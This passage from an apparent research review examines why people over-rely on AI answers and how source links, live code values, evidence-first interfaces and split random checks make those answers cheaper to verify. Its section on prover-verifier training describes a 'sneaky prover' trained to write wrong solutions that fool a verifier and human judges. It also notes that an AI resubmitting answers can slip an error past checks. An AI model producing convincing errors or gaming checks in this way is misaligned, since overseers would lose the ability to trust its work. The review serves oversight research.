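People opened documents less when they had an explanation, and this is firmer evidence because Warren and colleagues assigned explanations at random. The result fits the verification-cost account if people felt that the quotations had told them enough, but it also fits the idea that explanations reassure people. Reassurance should have made people accept more wrong verdicts. The experiment found no clear sign of that, but each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so it could have missed a modest increase.

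Other results are harder to explain by the effort of opening a source. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people hardly used the chatbot's links, even though the links were as easy to click as the search button. They may have wanted evidence from sources the chatbot hadn't chosen. The links may also have reassured people who were already inclined to trust the chatbot, but the experiment can't test this because every answer had links.

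Some people believe an answer because it appears to have evidence behind it. Participants who accepted ChatGPT's errors often told Si and colleagues that the explanation was convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. But Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found less overreliance when answers included sources, so any reassurance from the sources in their experiment must have been weaker than the help they gave.

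Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may only make it feel complete. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether people doubted an answer, checked it and relied on it in the end. In a table of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking, two as examining doubt and none as examining all three. They list the maze experiments under reliance alone.

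Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish trying to check an answer from checking it successfully, because people can open a source and still miss the error, as some of the prescribing students did. They cite a 2026 experiment in which Liu and colleagues recorded how 77 people used a language model that sometimes gave false information. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task first. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway, and measuring only final answers would not have distinguished them from people who never doubted it.

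## Designing explanations that are cheap to check

Someone checking a figure in an AI's answer may have to open the source, find the right line and compare it with the answer. Design can shorten each of these steps. Several research teams have built systems that do this, and most of the teams measured how long people took or how well people judged the answers.

### Linking each figure to its source

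An AI-written summary of a basketball game contains many figures, any of which could be wrong. Readers can check each one against the game statistics, but they first have to find it in a large table. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, built a system called SymGen to remove that search. The language model writes the name of a table field in place of each figure, and a simple program fills in the value. Readers can then hover over a figure to see which field it came from.

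Three of the researchers inspected the links in 20 summaries and judged more than 99% of the links correct. Links from a program that searched the table for matching values were correct less than half the time, because the same number can appear in many places.

In the main test, 60 people each judged whether four summaries, two with links and two without, contained an error. They earned a reward for correct judgements. With links, people took 20% less time on average but were no more likely to find an error. They also felt 5% more confident in their judgements.

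The way the researchers planted the errors may explain why the links didn't help people find more of them. They replaced one field with another whose value was within two units, so a player's rebounds might appear where the sentence was about assists. The figure still matched its linked field, and the reader had to notice that the field was the wrong one. The links also don't cover the words around the figures, which can be wrong too.

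Everyone in this experiment had to check, so it doesn't show whether more people would choose to check if they had links. A saving of 20% might not lead many more to do so. In the earlier example, where finding an error was worth 25 cents, a 3-cent check is worthwhile only if the AI is right less than 88% of the time. Cutting the cost of the check by a fifth raises that limit only to about 90%.

### Showing the result of every step

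In the maze experiments, the line that turned blue marked the exact point where the AI went wrong, but only a system that already knew about the error could draw it. An interface can instead show the result of every step and let people find the one that fails. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this for AI-written programs in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, using an editor that shows the values each line produces and updates them whenever the person changes the code. Without such a display, a programmer has to decide which values to print, add the print commands, run the program and match the output to the lines.

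Seventeen people, most of them students, tried the editor. Eight had live values, and nine could only run the code and read its output. Everyone saw five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and break ties alphabetically, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

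In the letter task, three people without live values accepted a program that settled ties wrongly. One had relied on a code comment about alphabetical order, which the code didn't follow. Five of the eight people with live values caught the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count. In the dog task, three people without live values ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Nobody with live values failed in either way, but the difference was not significant in either task (p = .206 for each), and one person accounted for two of the six failures.

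Live values did not clearly save time. The group that had them was 35 seconds faster on the dog task and almost four minutes slower on the letter task, but neither difference was statistically significant. The four-minute gap arose partly because people who missed the error finished early. Among people who did not submit a wrong program, the group with live values was 10 seconds faster. On the letter task, comparing speed alone would have favoured the editor without live values, even though people using it missed more errors.

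What the display shows also depends on the input. If the text has no tie, the values will not reveal that the program settles ties wrongly, so someone still has to choose good test cases.

### Comparing rival answers

Two of the people who missed the tie had run only one of the five suggestions. Some of the others gave different results, so running a second one could have warned them of a problem. Disagreement between answers is easy to spot because people don't need to know which answer is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since several answers from one model can share a mistake.

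Some participants without live values found it hard to distinguish the suggestions by their code alone, while some with live values said the display helped them choose. But everyone in the experiment saw all five suggestions, so Ferdowsi and colleagues did not measure the benefit of showing rival suggestions. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim, they caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Rival answers are probably most useful when each comes with something people can compare, such as the result of running it or the length of its path in Fok and Weld's shortest-exit maze.

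### Showing the evidence before the answer

People who see an answer first may look only for evidence that agrees with it. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched five graduate students check a chatbot's answers about food and disease against two tables of evidence. The students tended to read the answer and then search the tables for matching entries, and some stopped after a few rows.

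The chatbot drew on FoodAtlas, a database of links among foods, chemicals and diseases that software had extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Its answers could go wrong in three ways:

- The answer might not match the facts the system had retrieved.
- The system might have retrieved the wrong facts.
- The database itself might be wrong.

The researchers then built VArify, which first shows a summary and a map of the retrieved facts. The answer appears after the user ticks a box to say they have reviewed this material. Users can trace a fact to a sentence in the original paper, correct a search term and ask for a new answer.

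Six food scientists tried VArify. One wondered why a question about heart disease had produced so few results and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead. The same person traced an odd claim that blueberries contain curcumin to a paper in which researchers had injected curcumin into the berries. Comparing the answer with the retrieved facts would not have revealed either problem, because the facts themselves were incomplete or wrong.

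The delay confused one participant, and two sometimes overlooked the tick-box. A language model also writes the opening summary, so people may anchor on that instead of on the answer. Lee and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy, and they do not claim that VArify reduces overreliance. They also point out that if the system fails to retrieve a relevant fact, users who don't already know it get no warning.

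### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train the model itself to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small "verifier" to predict whether a solution is correct. They trained a "helpful prover" to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky prover" to write incorrect ones that fool it. They repeated the process to make the verifier harder to fool.

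People then judged solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover's solutions are meant to be wrong, so people were accepting more errors. Training against a verifier can therefore make a model's errors more convincing as well as its correct work clearer.

The accuracy gain on the helpful prover's solutions is also ambiguous, because people could have accepted more correct solutions without catching more wrong ones. A developer who wants to reduce overreliance would need to test people specifically on the errors the helpful model still makes.

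### Splitting a long check into short ones

A person who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check one line of it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a series of small checks can justify accepting an AI's claim. They draw on *interactive proofs*, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

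Suppose an AI produces a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and checks items from the list at random. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after a set number of passes.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, a check done badly always passes, so a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most

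1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

A false claim must go undetected in every check to pass, so the bounds on its chance of passing each check multiply. For a true claim to pass, the AI must supply adequate material and the person must check it correctly in every round. If these happen with probabilities of at least *a* and *c* in each round, a true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. More checks therefore give better protection against false claims but a weaker guarantee that a true claim will pass.

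Zhang, Foster and Sedoc illustrate this with an AI that has multiplied two 20×20 grids of numbers. A person can check the result by redoing the multiplication, which exposes any error if they do it perfectly, or by using a shortcut that tests the result against a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong result passes the shortcut test at most half the time. The researchers compare one full multiplication with five random tests, which together take the same effort.

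| | Chance of accepting a wrong result | Chance of accepting a right result |
|---|---|---|
| Target | at most 5% | at least 90% |
| One full multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five random tests | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

The full multiplication misses the first target because the researchers assume that a person gets it wrong 6.2% of the time. Five random tests meet both targets. Four would let through too many wrong results, and six would not guarantee that 90% of correct results pass.

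The researchers tested no people, so the comparison depends on how hard they assume each task is. When they halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets and accepts correct results more reliably than the five tests do. The guarantee also requires the bounds to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. An average success rate across many people can't establish this, because someone who has misunderstood the test will get it wrong all five times.

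Splitting a check creates several new ways to go wrong:

- **Small checks may expose very little.** If one of 100 schedule requirements fails, a random draw finds it only once in 100 tries. With a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, the organiser would need 332 passes to reach the 5% target. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks and, if done perfectly, would settle the matter.
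- **The parts may not add up to a sound verdict.** Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.
- **The AI may get repeated attempts.** The guarantee covers one fixed answer. If an AI submits ten different wrong answers and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time.

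Asking an AI follow-up questions counts as a check only if the questions have a known chance of exposing an error. In simulations with hard exam questions, one language model questioned another about its answers without following prescribed checks. With one pair of models, the questioner accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones.

### Changing the costs and the stakes

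Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest more general ways to discourage people from deferring to the AI. Designers can make deferring take more effort by forcing people through extra steps, make explanations easier to follow, or increase the benefit of a right answer. They also suggest making the task harder, because the red line helped most in hard mazes, but they concede that this often isn't feasible.

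The maze results are a better reason not to make tasks harder so that explanations help. People accepted far more wrong exits in hard mazes with the red line than in easy mazes without it. It makes more sense to focus on tasks that are already hard, and to add explanations only where people can use them to check the AI's answer.

Raising the stakes does little if people have no good way to check the answer, as with the film questions, or no time to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

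They also suggest making the task more enjoyable, but their experiments did not vary enjoyment and so don't show whether it reduces overreliance.

### Testing an explanation before release

A developer can find out whether an explanation helps by running a fairly simple experiment:

1. Collect real cases with known answers, including errors the AI actually made. Show the explanations the system gave for those errors, because an explanation written for a planted error may be easier to see through.
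2. Randomly assign people like the intended users to one of three groups. One works alone, one sees only the AI's answer, and one sees the answer with the explanation. Give all three the same tools and access to the same sources.
3. Record how long each decision takes and whether people open the evidence.
4. Count the AI errors people catch and the right answers they wrongly reject, and report the two separately.
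5. Adjust the results to the error rate expected in real use, and put a cost on each kind of mistake and on people's time.
6. Repeat the test after several weeks of use, when people may have stopped reading the explanations.

The test needs many wrong AI answers. Each group must make about 350 judgements of wrong answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%. That number rises if each person judges several answers, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. The errors should also vary in how obvious they are.

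To see why all these measures matter, suppose a firm uses an AI to decide whether supplier contracts allow early cancellation. The AI is right about 900 of 1,000 contracts, and the firm runs a test to decide whether to add a short written reason to each answer.

| | People alone | AI's answer only | Answer with written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per contract | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right decisions on the 100 contracts the AI got wrong | 70 | 60 | 35 |
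| Right decisions on the 900 contracts the AI got right | 780 | 846 | 882 |
| Right decisions in total | 850 | 906 | 917 |

With the written reason, people take half as long and are more accurate overall, but they catch only 35 of the AI's errors, compared with 60 when they see the answer alone. Accuracy rises only because they wrongly reject 18 right answers instead of 54. The results for people working without the AI show that seeing its answer already misled some people, and adding the written reason made this worse.

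The written reason saves about 33 hours of reading and prevents 36 wrong rejections, but it also leads to 25 more accepted errors. If each wrong rejection would waste an hour, the total saving is about 69 hours, so the written reason is worthwhile only if an accepted error loses the firm less than about 2.8 hours of work. An error that ties the firm to an expensive contract for another year would cost far more than that, so the firm should drop the written reason and perhaps test a quotation of the cancellation clause instead.

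### When to leave the explanation out

Sometimes no explanation can show whether the AI's answer is right, as when a judge has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of the factors behind the AI's prediction may then mostly affect how much the judge trusts it. The AI's record on similar cases would probably be more useful.

An explanation is also unnecessary if people can solve the case at a glance or a program can check the answer. For example, a program can compare every figure in a report with the source table and flag the ones that differ, leaving people to judge whether each figure belongs where it is.

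In other cases, it is better to help people with the task itself. Displays of live values show what a program does rather than why an AI wrote it that way, and programmers used them before they had AI assistants. This kind of help can still be useful after someone rejects the AI's answer, when an explanation of that answer may no longer help.

Helping people solve the task can also make checking more worthwhile. In the earlier model with an 80% accurate AI, cutting the cost of solving a case from 20 cents to 10 raises the value of a check from 5 cents to 7, because people who find an error have less work left to do. The remaining work can be substantial enough that people don't finish it. Ferdowsi and colleagues found that some people with live values recognised that their program was wrong but ran out of time trying to fix it.
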